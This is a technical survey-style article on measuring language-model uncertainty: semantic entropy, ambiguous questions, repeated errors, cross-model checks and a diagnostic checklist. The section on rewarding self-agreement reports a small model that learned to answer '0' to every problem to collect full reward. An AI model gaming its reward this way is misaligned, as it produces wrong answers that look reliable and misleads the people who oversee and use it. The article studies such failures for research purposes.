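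Tomov and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each method by how often it ranked the question the model knew less about above the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia questions with single answers, but 0.52 to 0.67 on two sets of questions where several answers could be valid.

Those low scores depend on a demanding definition of knowledge. Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting how often Wikipedia states each answer, so a model that always answers "oxygen" counts as very ignorant even though it is never wrong. Most users would be happy with any correct answer.

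*Why Don't You Know* (2026) uses that more practical standard. GPT-5 rewrote questions with several valid answers into three versions, and human annotators accepted, edited or rejected each one. This left 539 complete triplets. In the following example, the middle question comes from the paper and the other two are invented to match:

| Version | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| One valid answer | "Which faction supported the king in the English Civil War?" | The Royalists |
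| Several valid answers | "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." | Either faction |
| Underspecified | "Which faction supported the king in that civil war?" | Asking which war |

The study tested 16 methods on five models. The methods used token probabilities, agreement between draws, a combination of both, or the model's stated confidence. The main measure is a rejection score, the prediction rejection ratio. It discards answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the accuracy of those that remain. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding every wrong answer before any correct one scores 1. (The study stops after discarding 75% of the answers.)

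These are the rejection scores for semantic entropy:

| Model | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 |
| Average | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

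All 16 methods did worse on average when several answers were valid. Stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262. Semantic entropy's average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.72, a much smaller drop than Tomov and colleagues found with their stricter standard.

Results varied widely between models around this average. Semantic entropy's score hardly changed for two of the smaller models but fell by more than two thirds for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper suggests that small models may have learned only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it, while larger models have learned several and alternate between them. If so, a model that has learned more of the valid answers will look less certain. This explanation is plausible, but the figures for the strongest models rest on few errors. GPT-4.1 got only 28 single-answer questions and 44 multiple-answer questions wrong.

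A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering, gave similar results. When several answers were valid, a measure of similarity between draws fell from 0.729 to 0.405 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.506 to 0.314 for GPT-5.6.

### Underspecified questions

A question can also have several answers because it leaves something out. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could refer to dyslexia or an anagram. Another example is the question of which type of rock is most common in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite for the continents but mafic rock, such as basalt, for the ocean floor.

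In *Why Don't You Know*, the five models asked for clarification or declined to answer in only 23 of 2,695 responses to underspecified questions. Otherwise they chose one reading and answered it, often consistently. The prompt probably contributed to the low rate, since it told the models to provide only the answer. They might still notice that a question is underspecified if the prompt allowed them to say so.

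In the paper, underspecified questions received lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions. This makes the method unsafe, because an unclear question can pass a check that would have caught an ordinary guess. The paper concludes that underspecified questions lower measured uncertainty, but this comparison doesn't establish that removing information from a question makes a model's answers more stable.

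Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured how well scatter in a model's answers identifies ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, a dataset built for this purpose, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 with Llama 3.1 8B, barely better than guessing. Probes on the model's hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73, so the hidden states contain some information about ambiguity that the answers don't show. In the same study, another model labeled about 16% of TriviaQA questions as ambiguous. Researchers usually assume that each TriviaQA question has a single answer, so ambiguous questions may explain some of the apparent errors of fabrication detectors.

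Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, explain why answers are a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. Different readings can lead to the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. A model that knows the answer to only one reading may also give that answer for all of them. Conversely, two phrasings with the same meaning can produce different answers, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

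Their alternative asks a model to list possible clarifications of a question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups without answering any of them. For "When did the series The Office end?", the list would include the British and American versions. This method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633 on three benchmarks, against 0.609 for methods that compare answers, and used far fewer tokens. Both figures are low, so a person should still read the question, using the list of clarifications as a guide, before concluding that the model doesn't know the answer.

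### Differences in detail and slips in reasoning

Answers that differ only in detail can look like disagreement, as with the BSkyB launch date. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave their automatic grader a separate label for answers that were correct at a different level of detail, which made its grades more stable. These answers, together with those the grader couldn't assess, made up less than 5% of responses. The share could easily be higher on questions about dates and places.

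Slips are a different problem because some of the answers are wrong. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 97% of the time, independently. It will get all ten right in only 74% of draws (0.97 to the tenth power), even though it can do every step. Since a slip can happen at any step, the wrong answers will usually differ from one another. Ten draws might give the right answer, 74, seven times and 64, 84 and 72 once each. The best remedy is to take the most common answer or check the working, since looking up a fact wouldn't help.

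### Knowledge that a question fails to bring out

A model may also have learned a fact that it rarely or never gives as an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, product makers, record labels and book authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and added the reference answer if it was missing. They then trained a probe on the model's hidden states to judge whether each answer was correct.

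On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 draws were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 draws. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Nothing in ten ordinary draws would have suggested that the model had any information about the bus.

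Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, so the probe's success is evidence that the model has partial knowledge rather than knowledge it could readily use. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question, and the model might have produced some of the missing answers if the questions had been worded differently.

Calderon and colleagues did vary the wording. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and drew eight responses to each of ten questions about every fact. A fact counted as encoded if the model usually gave it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counted as known only if the model usually answered all four ordinary questions about it correctly. Two of these questions followed the direction of the source text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such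 as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when they could choose from a list of options. This suggests that the models had stored the facts but had difficulty retrieving them.

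The gap between encoded and known facts is partly a result of the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The leading text may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts. Even so, a wrong answer from a leading model about something on Wikipedia is weak evidence that the model has not encoded the fact. This may well not hold for obscure facts from outside Wikipedia.

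### Varying one source at a time

The causes need different remedies, so it would be useful to measure each separately. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by changing one thing at a time and computing semantic entropy over the five resulting answers. They changed the wording to measure ambiguity in the input, the random seed to measure randomness in sampling, and the model's parameters to measure gaps in knowledge. To vary the parameters, they used five copies of the model, each with a small set of extra parameters trained from a different seed.

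These are the AUROCs for predicting wrong answers on trivia questions and school mathematics problems:

| What changes | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Trivia, Gemma 3 27B | Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | Mathematics, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Parameters | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Seed | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |

The measure of missing knowledge was no better than guessing on trivia, where missing knowledge should matter most. This is probably because the five copies came from the same model and were briefly trained on the same data, so they had the same gaps.

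The paper's ambiguity score measures sensitivity to wording, much like the wording component in a G-study, so it can be high for a clear question and low for an ambiguous one. One of the paper's examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical had its American premiere on 10 December 1993. The question is clear, but its paraphrases produced different answers and a score of 0.72. "When did The Office end?" is ambiguous because it doesn't name the country, and faithful paraphrases would leave the country out too. If a model always assumed the American series, the score would be zero.

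The mathematics results suggest that uncertainty scores are poor at finding errors in reasoning, but these results are hard to trust. The average gap between the predicted and actual failure rates was 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores were near one end while the failure rate was near the other. This may point to a fault in the grading or in the clustering of long solutions.

Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources overlap and cannot be added up to a total. Combining them still helped predict errors on trivia. The failure rate was 17% when the wording and seed scores were both low, and 83% when both were high. So the method is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it doesn't reliably identify the cause. A better test of a cause is to remove it and see whether the answers become stable.

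### A diagnostic order for unstable answers

The checks below start with those that need no new draws. They remove simple causes before testing for subtler ones, because the simple causes would make the later results misleading. For example, a model that reasons for longer might settle on one of several valid answers, which could look like finally recalling a fact.

Ten draws are too few to detect most improvements. Even if nothing has changed, two sets of ten draws will show a difference as large as six matching draws versus nine about 30% of the time. With 30 draws per set, the equivalent difference (18 versus 27) occurs less than 2% of the time.

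1. Rescore the answers. Read the stored draws and decide by hand which ones agree. If the differences are only in phrasing or level of detail, the scoring was at fault and the model's answer is stable. If the answers conflict, as G12C and G12D do, go on to the next step.

2. Ask whether several answers could be right. Check each distinct answer against an outside source. If they are all valid, the variation is harmless and entropy says little about what the model knows. Asking for a complete list, or for the best answer by a stated criterion, gives a fairer test. If some answers are valid and others false, the model has partial knowledge, and each answer needs checking separately.

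3. Clarify the question. List its possible readings, write a specific version for each, and draw again. If each version gets its own stable answer, the original question was underspecified, and the remedy is to ask the user what they meant. For the Volvo question, this would mean adding the word "bus". If the answers to a specific version still scatter, the cause lies elsewhere. It is worth doing this for some stable answers too, because a model may have settled on a reading that the user didn't intend.

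4. Compare wordings. Take several draws for each of several equivalent wordings, including a reversed question if there is one. If some wordings give a stable answer and others don't, the model may have the fact but need the right cue. It may also be following a misleading cue, so the stable answer needs checking against a source. If the answers scatter equally under every wording, the model may be guessing or making slips, or none of the wordings may have brought out the fact.

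5. Allow more reasoning. Raise the reasoning setting, or ask the model to work through the problem before it answers. If a calculation settles on one correct result, the earlier differences were probably slips. If a factual answer becomes stable and correct, the model had either stored the fact or could infer it from others. A stable wrong answer means only that the model now makes the same mistake each time. If the scatter remains, missing knowledge becomes more likely, though in Calderon and colleagues' tests reasoning still failed to recover 35% to 60% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

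6. Supply the fact. Put a reliable passage containing the answer in the prompt, along with some similar details that would be wrong answers, so that the model has to find the right one. As a control, try a passage on the same subject that leaves the answer out. If only the passage with the answer produces stable, correct answers, the model either lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it. The test can't tell these apart, but looking the fact up solves both. If the control works as well, the model had the fact and needed more context to recall it. If neither passage works, more information is unlikely to help. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, describe two likely reasons: the model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the passage, or it may fail to extract the answer from it.

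## When a stable answer is still wrong

If a model learned from a faulty web page that sotorasib targets G12D, it may name G12D in all ten draws. The draws alone don't show whether a model learned the fact correctly.

Agreement can't expose this mistake because every draw contains it. When the answer is a number, one draw has three parts:

answer = fact + shared error + error of this draw

Averaging over draws reduces only the error that varies between draws. If the right answer is 100 and the model's answers centre on 120 with a standard deviation of 10, the average of ten draws has a standard error of 3.2, and the average of 1,000 draws has a standard error of 0.3. Both averages will be near 120, so extra draws only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. In classical test theory, the true score here is 120, because the error term covers only what changes between repetitions.

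Reliability coefficients don't detect stable wrong answers because they measure only consistency. A model that gets the same 70 of 100 questions right in every draw and the other 30 wrong has a reliability of exactly 1. Without an answer key, there is no way to tell from the draws which 30 questions it got wrong.

Generalizability theory can help detect some stable errors by treating the model as a facet. When one model repeats an error in every draw and wording, other models may not make it, and the error then shows up as variation between models. But adding models can't remove an error that they all share.

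### How often models repeat an error

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats in every draw. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They counted a self-consistent error when the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers fell into one semantic cluster, as determined by two-way entailment.

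The answers were sampled at temperature 0.5, which hides some variation. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that temperature changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. All fifteen draws then produce the likelier token 83% of the time, compared with 21% at temperature 1. Some of these errors would therefore probably have varied at temperature 1.

The study tested nine models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their mistakes.

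Tan and colleagues then tested how well detectors separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
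| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every error in the test has an entropy of zero and 20% of the correct answers vary a little, the AUROC is 0.40, because the detector ties on 80% of the comparisons and ranks the correct answer as more uncertain in the rest. The other rows are more informative because token probabilities and self-evaluation don't depend on comparing draws, yet they also did much worse on repeated errors. The probe did worse too, but it still found a useful signal in the model's hidden states.

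More recent models also repeat most of their errors on some tasks. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text, and wrote three variants for each kind of change. They then scored how well the answers to the original and its variants agreed:

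| | Observations | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of at least 0.8 | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Lower agreement | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Answers with low agreement were almost six times as likely to be wrong, so agreement helps identify errors. But a filter that accepted only consistent answers would let 60% of the errors through. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

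Each question appears many times in these totals, so the 1,213 errors come from far fewer different questions. Zhang and colleagues found similar results at every threshold from 0.5 to 1 and concluded that the problem doesn't depend on the threshold. But an original and three variants give only four answers, which can split in five ways, so many of those thresholds were bound to give the same result.

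The correlation between agreement and correctness was also weak in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), at 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 48% of one leading model's high-agreement answers were wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, identifies the model as GPT-4.1 and warns that the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions, so the 48% is only a rough figure. In the same study, shuffling the answer options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content.

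Long answers can also produce stable errors because later claims build on earlier ones. Once a model has written that a person was born in Vienna, it is more likely to add that they went to a Viennese school. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first fabrication in a run with those that came directly after it. In four models of up to 8 billion parameters, the later fabrications had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy and were almost four times as numerous. The comparison doesn't include true claims, so it can't show how many of these fabrications a detector would miss. The result is still a good reason to test each claim without the text that came before it.

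### Do detectors find errors or only inconsistency?

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi argue in *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) that fabrication detectors find inconsistency rather than incorrectness. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice benchmarks and varied the prompts by reordering the answer options, reordering the solved examples, or paraphrasing the text. They counted a question as stable if two randomly chosen prompts gave the same answer at least 80% of the time.

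Med-HALT is a benchmark of medical questions. On it, Llama 2 13B Chat had an average accuracy of 34.84%, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points between prompts. Yet 60.54% of its answers changed with the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, 34.55%, but changed only 31.03% of its answers. (These percentages count a question as changed if even one prompt gives a different answer, so they tend to rise with the number of prompts.)

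On a question about a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B gave different answers depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. Repeating the question with the options reordered would have raised doubts about the first model's answer but given false reassurance about the second's.

On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, most errors were stable, and Llama 2 13B Chat changed only 21.79% of its answers. One would expect this if the models had learned the misconceptions from the web. However, Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT and the solved examples on TruthfulQA, so part of the difference between the benchmarks may come from what was shuffled rather than from the kind of error.

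To test the detectors, they averaged each detector's scores over a model's correct answers and over its incorrect ones, then checked whether the two averages differed reliably across the 16 models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. With four detectors and three benchmarks, there were 12 tests of each kind. These are the numbers with a p-value below 0.05:

| Benchmark | Correct vs incorrect | Stable vs unstable |
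|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The claim fits TruthfulQA but is too strong for the other two benchmarks, where most tests showed a difference between correct and incorrect answers. A fairer conclusion is that these detectors respond to instability, which is a useful sign of error wherever errors tend to vary. The p-values also don't measure how well a detector separates individual answers, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge. The models they tested came out between 2021 and 2024 and had at most 30 billion parameters, so the balance between stable and unstable errors may well be different now.

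### How training can remove variation without adding knowledge

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then train it further, often on examples of good responses and on comparisons in which people or other models chose the better of two. This preference training makes the kinds of answers that raters favour more likely. If the raters can't tell which of several confident answers is true, the training can make one answer dominate without giving the model any new information.

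Suppose a model answers G12D with probability 0.5, G12C with 0.3 and G12V with 0.2, and G12D is wrong. Training then sharpens these probabilities to 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, as much as lowering the temperature to 0.2 would. The answers keep the same order, so the most likely one is still wrong. But the entropy has dropped from 1.03 to 0.31 nats, and the chance that ten draws all give G12D has risen from 0.1% to 43%.

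Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence of knowledge when training also makes a model more consistent on questions it can't answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions in some area and gives the same answer in all ten draws on 90% of those. If it also does this on 10% of the questions it doesn't know, then 90% of its unanimous answers reflect knowledge. If training raises the rate on unknown questions from 10% to 60% and leaves the other rate unchanged, only 60% of unanimous answers reflect knowledge (0.9 / 1.5).

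Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, a study from March 2026, measured how often ten draws formed a single cluster before and after this training. The test used 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers by how many pairs of adjacent letters they had in common:

| Models | After learning to predict text | After training on example responses | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | No public version | 28.5% |
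| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Preference training raised the share in both families with a public version of every stage, but only from three questions to eight for Zephyr and from none to one for Tulu 3. The large increase for Qwen3-14B was measured across all of its later training, so it can't be attributed to preference training alone. Models trained only to predict text also tend to ramble, which makes their answers look more varied when software compares characters rather than meanings.

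The choice of clustering method matters as much as the choice of model. On the same 200 questions, NLI models put all ten of Qwen3-14B's answers in one cluster for only 6% to 9% of questions, compared with 28.5% for letter pairs. On the full set of 790 questions, the share was 40% with letter pairs and 79% with embeddings. When Liu compared two embedding models on 50 questions, the numbers of clusters they found per question had a correlation of only 0.03. This more naturally suggests that the models differ in which answers they treat as equivalent, although the paper considers the comparison independent confirmation because both models found many single-cluster questions.

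The length of the answers also matters. With a limit of 40 tokens, 32% of 50 questions had all their answers in a single cluster, compared with 8% with a limit of 200. The shorter limit probably cut off many answers after similar opening words.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size has to be measured for each model. Liu suggests distrusting repeated draws if more than 5% of questions produce a single cluster. That rule would also reject a model that knew every answer, since its answers would be perfectly stable. The questions about invented people and works described earlier are a better test, because a model can't have learned the answers. If a model often gives the same fabricated answer ten times, its unanimous answers are weak evidence of correctness.

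Reasoning before answering can also concentrate a model's errors on the same wrong answer. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping each model's parameters the same, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. On 500 mathematics problems, this chance was higher with reasoning on, rising from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. It rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, though many of the individual differences were uncertain.

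Reasoning also cut the share of problems with fewer than half the draws correct from 37% to 14% on average. A user who turns on reasoning should therefore expect fewer errors, but also expect a check based on agreement to miss a larger share of those that remain.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some training methods reward a model for giving consistent answers. The model answers a problem several times, software treats the most common answer as correct, and every draw that matches it earns a reward. This needs no answer key, and it works well when the most common answer is usually right. If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them in 60% of draws, that answer is the majority in a set of nine draws 73% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If it is wrong, each reward for it makes it more likely to be the majority in the next set.

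*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers. The early votes depend on chance, so a correct answer with a small lead can still lose.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems with a reward for agreement among its answers. The model learned that answering "0" every time guaranteed agreement. It gave 0 as its final answer to a question about preparing a sugar solution and to one about the top speed of a wheel, and it earned the full reward for both, even though its reasoning contained the correct answers, 68.4 grams and a formula.

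*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. When the model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its sampled answers, the share of samples that did so rose much faster than when it was rewarded for giving the true answer, but without a corresponding improvement in accuracy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell sharply during training with a majority-vote reward.

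These failures are not inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checked answers. Its explanation is that wrong votes do less harm if the errors they introduce across a batch of problems have no common direction. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes safeguards such as requiring agreement across related questions, or intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. It notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

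Rewarding self-agreement can therefore make a model consistently wrong, at least in small models, but the evidence doesn't show how often this happens in commercial ones. There is also a reason not to choose between models by consistency alone. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that self-consistency was associated with vulnerability to known medical mistakes, even after accounting for the models' medical knowledge. The association held between models but not within one, so it can't identify which of a model's answers are wrong.

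### Asking a second model

A second model can expose an error that is stable in the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

If that rate held in the earlier example with 1,000 answers, a second model would share about 5 of the 50 repeated errors and could expose the other 45. But if it were also wrong on a tenth of the 900 questions the first model got right, it would raise 90 false alarms. If a question has one correct answer, a disagreement therefore shows that at least one model is wrong, but someone still has to find out which.

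The 9.6% is also favourable because the second model was five times as large and probably knew many answers that the first did not. The overlap was far greater in the finance study. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items. At the study's overall rates, each model would be consistently wrong on about 225 items in a set of that size, so roughly 70% of each model's consistent errors would be on items the other also got wrong. The two studies count overlap differently, since two models can both be wrong but give different answers. But with three options, two wrong models would choose the same wrong option half the time by chance alone.

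Zhang and colleagues report 3.54 times as much overlap as independent errors would produce. Their baseline of 45 items appears to count all shared errors, including inconsistent ones. If so, the like-for-like ratio would be about 6.3, since there were 282 shared errors in total.

Models can share errors for several reasons. Different companies train on many of the same web pages and reference works, so a popular misconception can reach all of their models. Some also train on text that other companies' models wrote, which can pass on mistakes. A misleading question can lead every model to the same wrong answer, and some questions are hard for all of them. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong.

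Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned the idea into a score that needs only the text of the answers. The score is the average difference in meaning between the model's answers and those of several other models. If one model answers G12D every time and four others always answer G12C, the first model's answers all agree with each other, but its score is at the maximum.

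Both methods used ten answers per question, either ten draws from one model or two from each of five models. The score across models was better on average on all ten tasks, with AUROC gains of up to 0.15. Among a model's most consistent answers, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the correct ones did. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

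The method works best when a question has one correct answer. The gain was small on TruthfulQA, where shared misconceptions probably also limit what other models can reveal. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that the score may be too low when the models have similar training data.

Tan and colleagues gave a second model the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. Combining this probe with the first model's probe raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on a different set of questions. In a comparison of four second models, choosing a large one improved the result by about 0.03, while choosing one from another family improved it by only 0.01. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a model with more knowledge.

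### Looking below the answers

Token-level signals can differ between two unanimous answers. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits, the raw scores a model computes for each token before the software converts them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores. If two tokens have logits of 20 and 18, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities. The method assumes that higher logits reflect more relevant training, so it treats the 5 and 3 case as less certain.

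On questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning, semantic entropy was always zero, so its AUROC was 0.50. The logit score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two sets of questions. The published baselines imply that 14% to 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong, so even a modest signal is useful. However, few hosted services return logits.

Token probabilities are easier to get. In Liu's study, their entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 on single-cluster questions. But the meaning of such signals can change with the settings. Althoubi found that a higher probability for the final answer's tokens predicted a correct answer in Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, but a wrong one with reasoning on. This is probably because the model reaches an answer during its reasoning, and the last tokens mostly repeat it. Investigators should test a token-level signal on labelled questions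 with the same model and settings before using it.

### Checking an outside source

An outside source can reveal an error that every model shares. Ganesh and colleagues, for example, used a keyword search to find relevant Wikipedia passages and added them to the prompt. Many answers became stable and correct, but some stable errors became unstable because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. This is partly an improvement for someone looking for errors, since an unstable error is easier to notice. Both benchmarks in this test came from Wikipedia, so the search was more likely to find the answer than it would be for many real questions.

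Comparing the answer directly with a source avoids relying on the model to use the passage correctly, but the source has to be independent of the error. Ten websites that copied the same false date are no better evidence than ten draws from one model, and a page written by a language model may repeat what other models have learned. For a drug's target, the approved label or the original research would be a much better source.

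### Checks before trusting a stable answer

The first four steps test for variation that did not appear in the original draws. If none appears, the answer may still be wrong, so an answer that matters should always go through the fifth step.

1. Confirm what the model is agreeing on. Read the full answers, make sure that none are refusals or cut-off text, and check that the model has read the question as intended, since an underspecified question can also get a stable answer.
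2. Try to break the agreement. Draw again at temperature 1, use new wordings and, for multiple-choice questions, shuffle the options. Ask for a specific detail, or reverse the question ("Which drug targets KRAS G12C?"). If the claim came from a long answer, ask about it in a fresh context.
3. Find out how stable the model is when it can't know the answer. Run a set of questions about invented items from the same subject area, as described earlier. If many of them get ten matching fabricated answers, give little weight to agreement in that area.
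4. Ask a strong model from another developer, with web search off. If it disagrees, look the answer up. If it agrees, the case is somewhat stronger, but less so for popular beliefs, hard questions and questions with few options.
5. Compare the answer with a reliable source that doesn't depend on a language model. Do this for every answer where a mistake would be costly, however stable it is.
6. When there are too many answers to look up, check a random sample of the unanimous ones in each subject. If 7 of 100 are wrong, the error rate among all the unanimous answers is probably between 3% and 14%. If the sample contains no errors, it takes 59 answers to put the rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Report the error rate alongside the stability score.
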